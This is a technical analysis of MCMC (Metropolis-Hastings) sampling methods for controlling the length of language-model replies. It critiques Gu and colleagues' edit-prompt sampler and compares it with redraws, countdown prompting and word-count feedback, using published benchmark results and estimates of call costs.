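Measurements of repeated rewriting suggest that strong preferences of this kind are common. In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave models a word whose letters add up to 100, with A counting as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. They collected 20,000 answers from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 different valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13, while GPT-5 Nano produced 645. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". If the proposal were symmetric, a chain that accepts every proposal would eventually visit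 all the words it can reach equally often.

The same experiment offers some support for a weaker assumption. In GPT-5 Nano's answers, the researchers measured the moves between every pair of words in 140 sets of three. Going round each set in one direction was about as likely as going round it in the other, as detailed balance requires. In a second task, an agent repeatedly revised mathematical formulas, and the researchers fitted a number to each formula for how strongly the agent tended to move towards it. Differences between these numbers predicted the log ratios of forward to reverse probabilities well, with a correlation of 0.92.

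So a rewriting prompt may satisfy detailed balance with respect to some distribution μ of its own, even though it isn't symmetric. In that case the sampler's rule has a definite target:

μ(y) f(y) S(y)

In the example of the long and short replies, μ is 0.25 and 0.75. Nothing in the experiment suggests that μ equals P. If they were equal, the first two factors would be exactly the intended target, and the judge's ratings would be an unwanted extra. The three-word test also leaves out any pair of words for which the model was never seen to make the reverse move, and the assumption is most likely to fail for those pairs. The results are for single words and formulas, so they may not carry over to whole replies.

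### The edit prompt

The neutral prompt was slow to fix the length because it gave the model no new information about its error. Gu and colleagues replaced it with an edit prompt that reports the current word count. The wording depends on how far the reply is from the target:

- If the reply is more than three words off, the prompt asks for a version with the right length. To shorten a summary, the model should focus on the core ideas and remove redundant details. To lengthen one, it should add details.
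- If the reply is within three words of the target, the prompt asks the model to delete or add exactly the missing number of words.

The researchers use the looser instruction for large errors because it leaves the model room to reorganize the text. In the run above, the 58-word reply gets the looser instruction, while the 52-word reply gets a request to delete two words.

Metropolis-Hastings allows the prompt to change with the current reply, but the reverse probability must then be computed with the prompt built from the proposed reply. To undo step 1, the model would have to turn the 52-word reply back into the original 58-word reply using a prompt to delete two words. Suppose the model makes the forward edit with probability 0.01 and the reverse edit with probability 0.00001. The ratio in step 1 then falls from 4.2 to 0.0042, so the sampler should reject this improvement more than 99%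 of the time.

In step 2 the correction raises the acceptance ratio instead. The model was told to delete two words but added three, which should be rare. The reverse move, from 55 words to 52, follows the instruction to shorten the reply. If the reverse move is ten times as likely as the forward one, the ratio rises from 0.41 to 4.1, and the sampler should always accept the longer reply. An exact rule has to cancel the prompt's bias towards the target length, even though that bias is the reason for using an edit prompt.

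A compliant reply has no length error to put in the prompt, and for general instructions with a maximum length, the prompts cover only replies that are too long. If the model never edits a compliant reply, q(y|y') is zero whenever the candidate y' complies. The exact acceptance ratio would then be zero for any finite score, and the chain would reject every compliant candidate.

### The upper bound on acceptance

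Gu and colleagues call the edit prompt's distribution an importance distribution, after importance sampling. In that method, one draws from a convenient distribution q in place of the intended distribution p and corrects each draw by the factor p/q. Here p is the distribution of candidates under the neutral prompt, and q is their distribution under the edit prompt. The corrected acceptance probability in the paper is

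A = [p(y'|y) / q(y'|y)] × min(1, [f(y') P(y'|x)] / [f(y) P(y|x)])

The user can't compute p/q. The researchers state that it is at most 1, so the second factor is an upper bound on A. They use this bound as the acceptance probability.

The formula with p/q included does make some sense. When p/q is at most 1, the chance of moving from y to y' is

q(y'|y) × A = p(y'|y) × min(1, [f(y') P(y'|x)] / [f(y) P(y|x)])

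The chain with the neutral prompt makes the same move at exactly this rate. The edit prompt would offer good candidates more often, but the sampler would accept them correspondingly less often, so sampling would be no faster. The speedup comes from dropping p/q, which also removes the correction.

The condition that p/q is at most 1 can't hold for every candidate unless both prompts give each candidate the same probability. Both distributions add up to 1, so if q is larger than p for some candidates, it must be smaller for others. For example, suppose the current reply has 58 words, and the neutral prompt produces a 50-word candidate 10% of the time while the edit prompt does so 60% of the time. All other candidates together then have a probability of 90% under the neutral prompt and 40% under the edit prompt. For at least some of them, p/q is 2.25 or more, so the supposed upper bound can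 be too low.

For candidates that the edit prompt favours, p/q is below 1 and the bound is valid, but using the bound as the acceptance probability makes those moves too frequent. In the example, moves to 50-word replies are six times as frequent as with the correction. Even an accurate p/q would only restore the chain with the neutral prompt, which isn't symmetric either.

### How much the loss of quality matters

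Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound may raise acceptance rates and lower the quality of the text, but they say that the abilities of language models "mitigate this risk to an almost negligible level". This is a reasonable answer to the concern about quality, because a capable model can usually shorten a summary by two words without making it worse. If every candidate is good, accepting too many of them does little harm to any one reply.

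The sampler can make the text worse, because it accepts any candidate of the right length, however the judge rates it. In one published example, the sampler cut a humorous list of ten items to fit a 50-word limit. The shortened list includes "Choking on a whoopee" and "Sneezing from feather", which look like phrases that have lost a word.

The reply leaves out how often each text appears. Even if both 50-word summaries in the earlier case were excellent, the sampler would return the one without the example three times as often. This doesn't matter to someone who needs a single summary of the right length, but it does to someone measuring how often the model's 50-word summaries leave out an important fact, because the result would partly reflect how the model shortens text. Better models won't solve this problem, because they are even less likely to reverse their edits.

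*Verbalized Particle Posterior* also leaves out the proposal probabilities, but it is more explicit that this breaks exact detailed balance, and it calls its method "MCMC-like" (MCMC stands for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that includes Metropolis-Hastings). It also found that an inexact acceptance step can still be useful. On a task where the model had to discover that a label depended on whether the sum of a number's digits was even, the step raised accuracy by 22.2 percentage points over accepting every revision, because it prevented a bad revision from replacing a good hypothesis. The acceptance step in the length sampler can help in the same way, for example by keeping a 52-word reply when the proposed replacement has 55 words.

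### A version that keeps detailed balance

An exact sampler for black-box models can keep the word counter but has to drop the judge's estimate of P and the edit prompt. The simplest version is the redraw chain described earlier, with a finite score such as f(y) = exp(−λ × distance from the target). A larger λ makes the constraint stricter. The user sets the number of steps in advance, so the chain doesn't stop at the first reply that meets the constraint.

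With λ = 0.5, a move from 58 words to 52 has a ratio of e³, or about 20, so the sampler accepts it. A move from 52 words to 55 has a ratio of e^(−1.5), so the sampler accepts it 22% of the time. The chain continues after reaching a 50-word reply, and from there it accepts a 51-word candidate 61% of the time. A user who wants only 50-word replies can instead return the first redraw with 50 words.

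Knowing the model's typical length error can still help if the user adjusts the prompt before the run. If trial replies to a request for 50 words average 56, the user could ask for 44 words instead and keep that request throughout. More replies may then have the right length. The new prompt changes the base distribution, but the redraw rule remains exact for the new distribution.

Suffix proposals are also exact if the interface can continue a supplied opening and the acceptance ratio includes the factor n/n', where n and n' are the token counts of the current reply and the candidate. If the 52-word reply has 68 tokens and the 55-word candidate has 72, the acceptance probability falls from 0.22 to 0.22 × 68/72 = 0.21. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same rule for scores of the form exp(−λφ), where φ is a number computed from the text.

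In a redraw chain, the user can also treat the judge's ratings as a second score and accept with probability min(1, [f(y') S(y')] / [f(y) S(y)]). The target distribution is then proportional to f(y) S(y) P(y|x), which favours replies that are well written, close to the right length and likely under the model. To keep the sampling exact, the judge should rate each reply separately, and the program should store the ratings as in the pseudo-marginal method.

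Edits are safe for finding a starting point. The user can run the published sampler until it produces a 50-word reply, then switch to suffix proposals with the hard target, so that the chain accepts only 50-word replies. The influence of the starting reply fades as the chain runs, if the chain can reach the other compliant replies. Starting from an edited reply has little benefit when the proposals are redraws. If one redraw in ten complies, the chain still has a 10% chance of being at its starting reply after 22 steps, and the user could simply return the first redraw that complies.

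Using edits throughout the run requires the missing probabilities. An open-weight model can provide them if the user also writes an edit prompt for replies that already have the right length. With a closed model, the user can try to estimate them using an open one. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) does this when sampling prompts for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A model proposes revisions to a prompt, and the acceptance rule includes the probabilities of both the revision and its reversal. Where the closed model doesn't provide these probabilities, an open version of Llama 3.1 70B is used to estimate them.

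This keeps every term in the acceptance ratio, but the terms are estimates. When a model writes feedback before revising a prompt, the probability of the revision is a sum over all the feedback the model could have written, and Ross and colleagues estimate such sums from a single sample. The substitute model's probabilities also differ from the closed model's. For a 60-token reply, an average error of 0.05 nats per token changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 20.

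## How well is length controlled, and which part of the method does the work?

In the published experiments, the length sampler usually produced text of the requested length. It doesn't draw from the distribution that Gu and colleagues name, but that matters less than length to someone who needs a single 50-word summary. Most of the accuracy in length seems to come from giving the model many attempts and telling it how far off each one was. The acceptance test shows little sign of improving accuracy.

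### Summaries of an exact length

Gu and colleagues used 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset and set the target length for each to the word count of its reference summary. They ran 16 parallel chains of up to five iterations for the four open-weight models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one chain of up to 15 iterations for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared the method with a plain request for the exact number of words and with InstructCMP, an earlier prompt designed for compressing text to a given length.

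| Model | Plain request | InstructCMP | Sampler | Average error, plain request | Average error, sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.1% | 4.5% | 81.6% | 11.42 words | 0.24 words |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.2% | 4.1% | 86.4% | 8.64 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1% | 9.8% | 78.6% | 4.78 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 10.8% | 100.0% | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1% | 32.5% | 95.0% | 8.29 | 0.14 |
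| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 35.3% | 99.2% | 2.10 | 0.01 |

The percentages are the shares of summaries with exactly the right length. A plain request is more useful than these percentages indicate if the user can tolerate small errors, because GPT-4 missed the requested length by only about two words on average.

Summary quality hardly changed on the automatic measures. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference, fell by at most 0.01. BERTScore, which compares meanings using a neural network, stayed between 0.88 and 0.89. But these measures are too coarse to rule out a modest loss of quality. Llama 2 and GPT-4 get nearly the same BERTScore, and GPT-4 gets a lower ROUGE score than Llama 3.

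Three doctoral students also compared the sampler's summaries with the plain ones, without knowing which was which, on 100 articles for each of two models. For Qwen 2.5, they preferred the sampler's summary in 71% of cases and the plain one in 17%; for Llama 3.1, the figures were 58% and 28%. Three language models acting as judges gave similar results, and the paper's headline "human evaluation" combines their judgments with the students'.

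This is some evidence that the edits don't damage the text, but it doesn't show that the sampler improves it at a fixed length. The evaluators judged informativeness and conciseness, and the two summaries usually differed in length. Gu and colleagues attribute their slightly lower ROUGE scores to ROUGE favoring longer texts. If the plain summaries did tend to be longer, the evaluators may have preferred the sampler's partly because they were shorter.

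### Answers with a maximum length

The other two datasets, Alpaca-Eval-LI (802 instructions) and MT-Bench-LI (240), limit each response to the length of a reference answer. This task is easier, and the Llama models and GPT-3.5 already complied 79% to 92% of the time. GPT-4 did much worse with a plain request, at 37.2% and 54.7%, but InstructCMP raised this to 82.4% and 84.0%. With the sampler, every model complied at least 98.6% of the time.

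Gu and colleagues also report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the model's answer beat a baseline answer. A language model judged quality, but any answer over the length limit lost automatically. Dividing the win rate by the compliance rate therefore gives the share of compliant answers that won.

| Model and dataset | Compliance, plain → sampler | Win rate, plain → sampler | Compliant answers that won, plain → sampler |
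|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca-Eval-LI | 91.6% → 99.8% | 71.6% → 76.7% | 78% → 77% |
| Llama 3.1, MT-Bench-LI | 80.4% → 98.8% | 35.2% → 42.9% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4, Alpaca-Eval-LI | 37.2% → 99.2% | 30.2% → 92.0% | 81% → 93% |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench-LI | 54.7% → 98.8% | 27.4% → 63.7% | 50% → 64% |

For Llama 3.1, the whole gain comes from compliance. The share of wins among GPT-4's compliant answers rose, but the two groups of answers cover different instructions. The plain group includes only instructions for which GPT-4 stayed within the limit unprompted, and the baseline may have been stronger on those.

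### Redraws, rewrites and edits compared

To separate the effects of the method's parts, Gu and colleagues ran three versions on the news summaries, each with one chain and five iterations. The first samples a new summary at each iteration and keeps the one closest to the target length. The second uses the neutral rewriting prompt with the acceptance test. The third, the full method, uses the edit prompt with the same test.

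The redraw version is easy to predict. If a fresh reply has the right length with probability p, at least one of n independent replies does with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five iterations plus the first reply make n = 6. The predictions below take p from the plain request.

| Model | Plain request | Six redraws, predicted | Six redraws, measured | Rewrites + test | Edits + test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
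| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 38.2% | 38.8% | 40.2% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1% | 43.6% | 30.7% | 30.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.2% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 14.1% | 24.6% |

For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the results of redrawing are almost exactly what we would expect from independent draws. Rewriting with the acceptance test does no better than redrawing for any of the three models. With 1,000 articles, each percentage has a standard error of 1 to 1.6 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable for both Llama models, and rewriting is probably slightly worse than redrawing for Qwen. The average length error was larger with rewriting for all three models (4.73 words against 3.54 for Qwen), partly because redrawing always keeps the best reply, while the chain sometimes moves to a worse one under the acceptance test.

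Changing the prompt makes a large difference for Llama 3.1, raising accuracy by 53 points. The gains are smaller for Qwen 2.5 (10.5 points) and Llama 3 (6.3 points), which Gu and colleagues attribute to weaker instruction following.

Llama 3's redraws fell well short of the prediction, most likely because some articles were much harder than others. The formula assumes the same p for every article. If p varies, extra attempts go to waste on articles where the model has already succeeded or almost never will. For example, if p were 24% for 38% of the articles and zero for the rest, the average would still be 9.1%, but six redraws would succeed on 30.7% of the articles, the measured figure. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but it would have the same effect. An article might be hard because its reference summary is far shorter or longer than what the model tends to write.

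Longer runs also suggest that some articles were harder than others. With up to 100 redraws, Llama 3.1 reached 95.3%, but it would be expected to exceed 99.9% if all articles were equally difficult. There were probably some articles for which a fresh summary almost never had the right length. The edit version reached 100% under the same limit.

### How much comes from extra attempts

The main results compare a single plain reply with a method that may generate dozens, so part of the improvement comes from the extra attempts. This is clearest for GPT-4, whose base rate on the news summaries is 15.7%. At that rate, at least one of 16 independent replies would succeed 93.5% of the time. With a limit of 15 iterations, Gu and colleagues measured 93.8% for redraws and 98.0% for edits. Redrawing alone therefore gives GPT-4 most of the improvement, although it takes more attempts.

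Edits matter more when fresh replies keep missing the length limit. On Alpaca-Eval-LI, redraws brought GPT-4 to only 77.3%, while edits brought it to 98.2%. If all the instructions were equally difficult, redraws should have reached over 99.9%, so GPT-4 must have exceeded the limit nearly every time on roughly a fifth of them. The rewriting version also had its best result on this dataset, at 93.6%. On GPT-4's other two datasets, it did worse than redrawing, with 91.4% against 93.8% on the news summaries and 78.3% against 83.7% on MT-Bench-LI. The rewriting version changes both the prompt and the selection rule, so either could explain its success on Alpaca-Eval-LI.

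The weaker open models depend heavily on parallel chains. Going from one chain to 16 raised the edit version's success rate from 24.6% to 86.4% for Qwen 2.5 and from 36.4% to 78.6% for Llama 3. Sixteen chains can produce 80 candidates in five iterations. At Qwen's base rate, at least one of 80 independent redraws would succeed about 93% of the time if all the articles were equally hard. The articles vary somewhat in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. Gu and colleagues didn't run redraws at this scale, so their headline result for Qwen doesn't show that edits beat the same number of fresh replies.

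The paper concludes that extra iterations help more than extra chains, because Llama 3.1 reached 98.9% with two chains and five iterations but 86.4% with 16 chains and one iteration. Qwen 2.5 follows the same pattern, at 38.7% and 25.4%. For Llama 3 the two settings are about equal, at 47.2% and 48.3%, even though the second generates more candidates.

### The missing control

None of these runs uses the edit prompt without the acceptance test, so we can't tell how much of the 93.3% for Llama 3.1 depends on Metropolis-Hastings and how much a simple loop would achieve by reporting the word count and always keeping the new version.

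Because the sampler always accepts a candidate of the right length, the acceptance test can't affect accuracy in the first iteration. With 16 chains, Llama 3.1 reached 86.4% accuracy after that iteration, so the test could account for at most the remaining 13.6 points. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 were at 48.3% and 25.4% after one iteration, so the test could have contributed more to their final accuracy.

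From the second iteration on, the test affects length only by determining which reply the model edits next. This could help if the model's edits sometimes increase the length error, because the test would often return the chain to the better version. Whether that happens often enough to matter depends on the model.

### Counting down in a single reply

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, control length without iteration. Their method, CAPEL, prompts the model to write a number before each word, counting down from the target length to zero. For a five-word reply, the model writes 5 and a word, then 4 and a word, and so on. A program then removes the numbers.

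This works because the model no longer has to track the count internally. When Xie and Lee asked 11 models how many words or characters a short text contained, accuracy was at least 95% when the answer was one or two but below 20% when it was ten. With the countdown, the model only has to subtract one from the last number it wrote. Counting in larger steps would require it to track several words between numbers, which is the task it fails at.

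On MT-Bench-LI, Xie and Lee turned the maximum lengths into exact targets and then merged duplicates, which left 175 cases. They used o4-mini to score the answers.

| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, CAPEL | Quality, plain request | Quality, CAPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 63.4% | 5.24 | 5.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% | 73.7% | 5.73 | 5.03 |
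| o4-mini | 46.9% | 80.6% | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.3% | 40.6% | 3.65 | 3.98 |

Xie and Lee write in the text that GPT-4.1 reached 96.3% accuracy, but both of their tables list 74.9%. They claim in the abstract that the method preserves quality, which is true for some models but not for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3. Asking GPT-4.1 to write an ordinary draft and then revise it with a countdown in the same reply raised its quality score to 5.33 and lowered its accuracy to 66.9%.

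Qwen3 8B hit the exact length far more often on this dataset, but its misses could be large, and its average error rose from 23 words to 464. On the hardest test, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words or characters, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was 39.1% with the countdown and 4.5% without it. On open-ended text of up to 1,000 words, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 94.2%.

*Plan-and-Write* (2025), another single-prompt method, combines a structured plan with explicit word counting. It had a smaller effect. It helped five of the seven models tested, and the largest reduction in average length error was 37.6%.

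### CAPEL's version of the sampler

Xie and Lee also compared CAPEL with a modified version of the Metropolis-Hastings sampler. They say the sampler can enforce only a maximum length, although Gu and colleagues had tested it on exact lengths. To adapt it, they discarded every candidate longer than the target. With a 50-word target, this rules out a move from 58 words to 52, which the original sampler would accept at once. They also used one candidate per step, for up to 15 steps.

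The decoding settings also caused a problem. Xie and Lee set the temperature to 0 for mathematics, coding, reasoning and extraction questions, and to 0.1 for science and humanities. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time. If the sampler rejects a candidate and prompts the model again with the same current reply, it will probably get the same candidate.

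The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether CAPEL beats the original sampler. But Xie and Lee ran versions with and without the acceptance test, which is close to the missing control. One version uses only the test. Another drops the test and keeps the whole conversation, including all earlier attempts, in the prompt. The third uses both the test and the full conversation.

| Model | Test only | Conversation only | Both |
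|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.0% | 67.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.9% | 44.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.4% | 24.0% | 21.7% |

Adding the test to the conversation changed the three models' accuracy by −4.5, +1.7 and −2.3 points. With 175 cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Keeping the conversation helped all three, perhaps partly because it changes the prompt at every step, which avoids the repetition at temperature 0.

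The acceptance test may have improved quality, however. When the conversation was kept, adding the test raised the judge's score from 3.74 to 6.30 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 4.12 to 5.27 for GPT-4.1 nano, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 5.78. A gain is plausible because the test includes a quality rating, so it can reject a poor revision that is still the wrong length. These scores are the best evidence for the acceptance test, but they come from a modified sampler and a single judge.

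For GPT-4.1, iterative revision without the test nearly matched CAPEL on length (67.4% against 74.9%) and scored much higher on quality (5.78 against 4.06). CAPEL's advantage is that it needs only one reply.

### Asking for an exact length in 2026

Newer models still often miss an exact word count when they have no counter. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 short questions, requiring answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and collected three answers to each question in June 2026. Eleven models hit the exact count in 49.5% of answers on average. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 82.3%, followed by GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off (62.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.3%), GPT-4.1 mini (55.3%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (55.0%). Kimi K2.6 scored 34.3%.

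A small tolerance makes the task much easier. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, six models had an average success rate of 89.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the request. The average fell from 49.5% to 28.9% when the instruction changed from "Answer using exactly N words" to "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 54.7% to 4.7%, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost only three points. Negative phrasing explains only part of the drop, since moving the number to the end of a positive instruction also lowered accuracy among nine models, from 54.9% to 36.7%.

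For a sampler that redraws when a text misses the target length, these percentages are the chances that a single draw succeeds, so a better-worded request can greatly reduce the number of draws. It helps to compare a few wordings before the run and then keep one.

### Telling current models their word count

Length is harder to control in longer texts, but the strongest models can now correct it almost perfectly when a program reports the error. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set 480 tasks, each with an exact target between 10 and 500 words and three to five required words or phrases. After every failed draft, a program reported the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model then revised the draft, up to eight times. There was no acceptance test, so each revision replaced the previous draft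 even if it was worse.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, along with the same independent-draw prediction as before for six fresh drafts.

| Model | First draft | Six fresh drafts, predicted | After 5 revisions | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 27.4% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 36.5% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 13.0% | 77.5% | 88.1% |
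| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 19.2% | 67.3% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9% | 10.9% | 7.9% | 9.6% |

The best available substitute for the missing control is a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 revised their drafts without an acceptance test, a judge or parallel chains. Their success rates rose from under 8% to at least 99%. Extra attempts alone can't explain the gain, because six fresh drafts would succeed on only about a third of the tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Gu and colleagues used, five revisions reached 67.3%, compared with 93.3% for their sampler. But the two results differ in more than the acceptance test, since the newer tasks also require certain phrases and much longer texts.

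For Qwen3 8B, feedback did no better than the prediction for fresh drafts, which fits the small gain that Gu and colleagues found with Qwen 2.5. Jiang and colleagues traced the problem to how models respond to feedback. They gave several models the same texts and asked for changes of 1 to 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B moved the word count in the right direction 90.1% of the time, while Qwen3 8B did so only 47.4% of the time and left the count unchanged in 49.8% of cases. The quality of the first draft wasn't the main cause, because when Llama 3.1 8B and three other open models revised identical drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the others'.

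In the same experiment, 21.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's edits increased the length error, and an acceptance test would reject many of them. But repetition is a more common failure. Across all 19 models, 84.8% of the failed runs on exact-length tasks returned to an earlier draft word for word, and 55.4% ended with three identical drafts in a row. If the candidate is identical to the current reply, accepting it has the same result as rejecting it, so an acceptance test can't end the repetition, though a fresh redraw might.

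In 83 runs where Llama 3.1 8B had started to repeat itself, showing the model only the task, the current draft and the feedback, instead of the full history, raised the success rate from 10.8% to 21.7%. The edit prompt of Gu and colleagues already leaves out older attempts, so their sampler may avoid some of this repetition.

### Counting while the model writes

A program can also give the model a word count while it is still writing. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, first asked three models to estimate the length of their own summaries, and found that the errors grew with the length of the text. They then interrupted the model at the end of each sentence, inserted the number of words so far, and let it continue. This running count should help most with long replies, because the models' own estimates are worse there.

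On summaries of government reports with targets of 100 to 400 words, the share within 10 words of the target rose from 14.3% to 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.1% to 47.5% for Qwen3 8B. A judge's quality scores fell slightly, from 4.81 to 4.72 and from 4.95 to 4.93. Qwen3 8B therefore used a running count well, although it responded poorly to corrections of finished text in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The tasks differ, but a weak model may find it easier to plan the next sentence around a known count than to change a finished text by an exact number of words.

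Like the suffix proposal, this method requires an interface that can continue a partial reply. Many newer closed models lack one, so their users have to count the words after the model has finished and send the number back.

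## How many model calls does sampling take?

The number of model calls depends on how many steps the chain needs and how many calls each step takes. Redraws are the simplest case, because for them we can calculate the number of steps from the scores of the model's ordinary replies.

### Redraws and rejection sampling

Once a redraw chain with a hard target has a compliant reply, it accepts every compliant candidate and rejects the rest, just as rejection sampling does. Its current reply is therefore always the latest compliant draw.

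The first compliant draw already follows the hard target. For it to be a particular reply y on draw k, the model must miss k − 1 times and then write y, which has probability

(1 − p)^(k−1) × P(y|x)

Adding this up over every k gives P(y|x)/p, the hard target. The average number of draws is 1/p, or ten when p = 0.1.

Under a hard constraint, the repeats that Metropolis-Hastings records make averages less precise. At p = 0.1, 1,000 redraws contain about 100 compliant replies, each an independent draw from the target. The chain's record of the same run has 1,000 entries, but by chance it repeats some replies far more often than others, so an average over it is only as precise as an average over 53 independent replies. A user can safely list each compliant draw once instead, because every compliant reply stays in place equally long on average. This is not true with a soft score, where dropping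 the repeats distorts the results.

### A bound for soft scores

For a soft score, let M be the largest possible score divided by the average score of replies drawn from the model. After T redraws, the chain's distance from the target is at most

(1 − 1/M)^T

Distance here means total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any group of replies.

The chance of moving from the current reply y to another reply y' is P(y'|x) × min(1, f(y')/f(y)). Since no score exceeds f_max, this is at least P(y'|x) × f(y')/f_max, which equals π(y'|x)/M and does not depend on y. We can therefore treat each step as a draw from the target with probability 1/M and some other move the rest of the time. After the first draw from the target, later steps preserve the target distribution. The chance of no such draw in T steps is (1 − 1/M)^T.

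In the toy example, where 10% of replies have the required 50 words, the bound gives:

| Score | M | Redraws to come within 1% | Target share with 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + distance in words) | 3.75 | 15 | 37.5% |
| exp(−distance in words) | 7.1 | 31 | 71% |
| 1 for exactly 50 words, otherwise 0 | 10 | 44 | 100% |

These numbers hold for any starting reply. With the first score, a chain that starts from a fresh reply needs 11 steps.

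The softer targets are quicker to reach because they allow some replies of the wrong length. If the user discards those replies, sampling is no longer quicker. With the first score, a user needs 2.67 draws from the soft target to get one 50-word reply, and each draw takes 3.75 redraws by the method below, which makes ten redraws in total, the same as 1/p.

Rejection sampling also works for a soft score if the user knows the largest possible value, which is 1 for all three scores in the table. The program keeps each draw with probability f(y)/f_max and returns the first one it keeps. That reply is an exact draw from the soft target, and getting it takes M redraws on average. The chance of still having no reply after T redraws is (1 − 1/M)^T, the same as the bound for the chain. A chain of redraws therefore has no advantage over rejection sampling for someone who wants a single reply. Metropolis-Hastings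 can save calls only when its proposals keep something useful from the current reply.

### The cost of one step

Suppose an article and its instructions come to 1,000 tokens and a summary to 70. Leaving out the short instructions that edits and judgements add, the costs per step are roughly:

| Step | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw | 1 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Suffix | 1 | 1,035 | 35 |
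| Edit and judge | 2 | 2,210 | 90 |

The last row assumes that the judge returns only its ten scores, five for each summary. An edit prompt contains the article and the current summary, and the judge's prompt contains the article and both summaries.

For each suffix proposal, the model generates half a reply on average. Faria and Smith calculate that a chain of T replies, each N tokens long, requires generating (T + 1)N/2 tokens, compared with TN for T independent replies. But the replies in the chain share their openings, so they carry less information than independent ones.

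Most of the text the model processes is the same article, repeated across calls. Serving software can store its intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuse them in later requests that start the same way. Redraws benefit most, because the whole prompt repeats. A suffix proposal can also reuse the results for the opening it keeps. Gu and colleagues' edit prompt begins with the original request, so only the current reply and the report on its length are new. The judge's prompt starts differently, so it needs its own stored results.

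Caching doesn't remove the wait between steps. Suffix proposals and edits have to run in order, because each starts from the text kept after the last acceptance decision. Faria and Smith note that this delay remains no matter how much computing power is available. By contrast, a program can request 20 redraws at once and receive them in about the time of one, if the provider has the capacity.

When a model reasons before it answers, its hidden reasoning can be far longer than a 70-token summary. The total number of tokens generated then depends more on the number of calls than on how much of the visible reply each call rewrites.

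### Steps to the first success

Gu and colleagues measured how many steps a single chain took to reach the required length, not counting the first reply. They stopped the chain after 100 steps for Llama 3.1 and after 15 for GPT-4. The table gives the average number of steps. The averages in brackets count each failed run as taking the maximum number of steps.

| Model and task | Redraw | Rewrite | Edit |
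|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, news summaries | 18.6 (22.4) | 17.1 (20.4) | 2.4 (2.4) |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca-Eval-LI | 0.6 (2.6) | 0.9 (5.6) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Llama 3.1, MT-Bench-LI | 3.0 (5.0) | 3.3 (6.5) | 0.8 (1.3) |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 2.6 (3.4) | 2.5 (3.6) | 1.0 (1.3) |
| GPT-4, Alpaca-Eval-LI | 2.5 (5.3) | 3.0 (3.8) | 0.4 (0.7) |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench-LI | 1.3 (3.5) | 1.8 (4.7) | 0.1 (0.1) |

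The published averages must leave out the failed runs. On Alpaca-Eval-LI, GPT-4's redraws failed on 22.7% of instructions. At 15 steps each, these failures alone would bring the average to 3.4 steps, above the published 2.5. Including the failures increases the advantage of edits, which seldom failed, and reverses the ranking of redraws and rewrites for GPT-4 on that dataset.

The hit rates give a rough check on the redraw figures. At 7.7%, Llama 3.1 should need an average of 12 further draws after the first if all articles were equally hard. They weren't, so the reported 18.6 is plausible. On the same assumption, with a hit rate of 15.7% and a limit of 15, GPT-4's successful runs should average 4.3 steps, but the reported figure is 2.6. Differences in difficulty can't explain this gap, because they would also have lowered the success rate, which was almost exactly what equal difficulty predicts.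 The GPT-4 step counts should therefore be treated as approximate.

Edits save less when we count model calls. For Llama 3.1 on the news summaries, a successful run takes 19.6 calls with redraws and up to 5.8 with edits. The 5.8 calls consist of the first reply, 2.4 edits and 2.4 judgements. For GPT-4, a run takes 3.6 calls with redraws and 3.0 with edits. The program can skip the judge when a candidate has the right length, because the sampler accepts it anyway. This reduces the totals with edits to about 4.9 calls for Llama 3.1 and about 2.2 for GPT-4.

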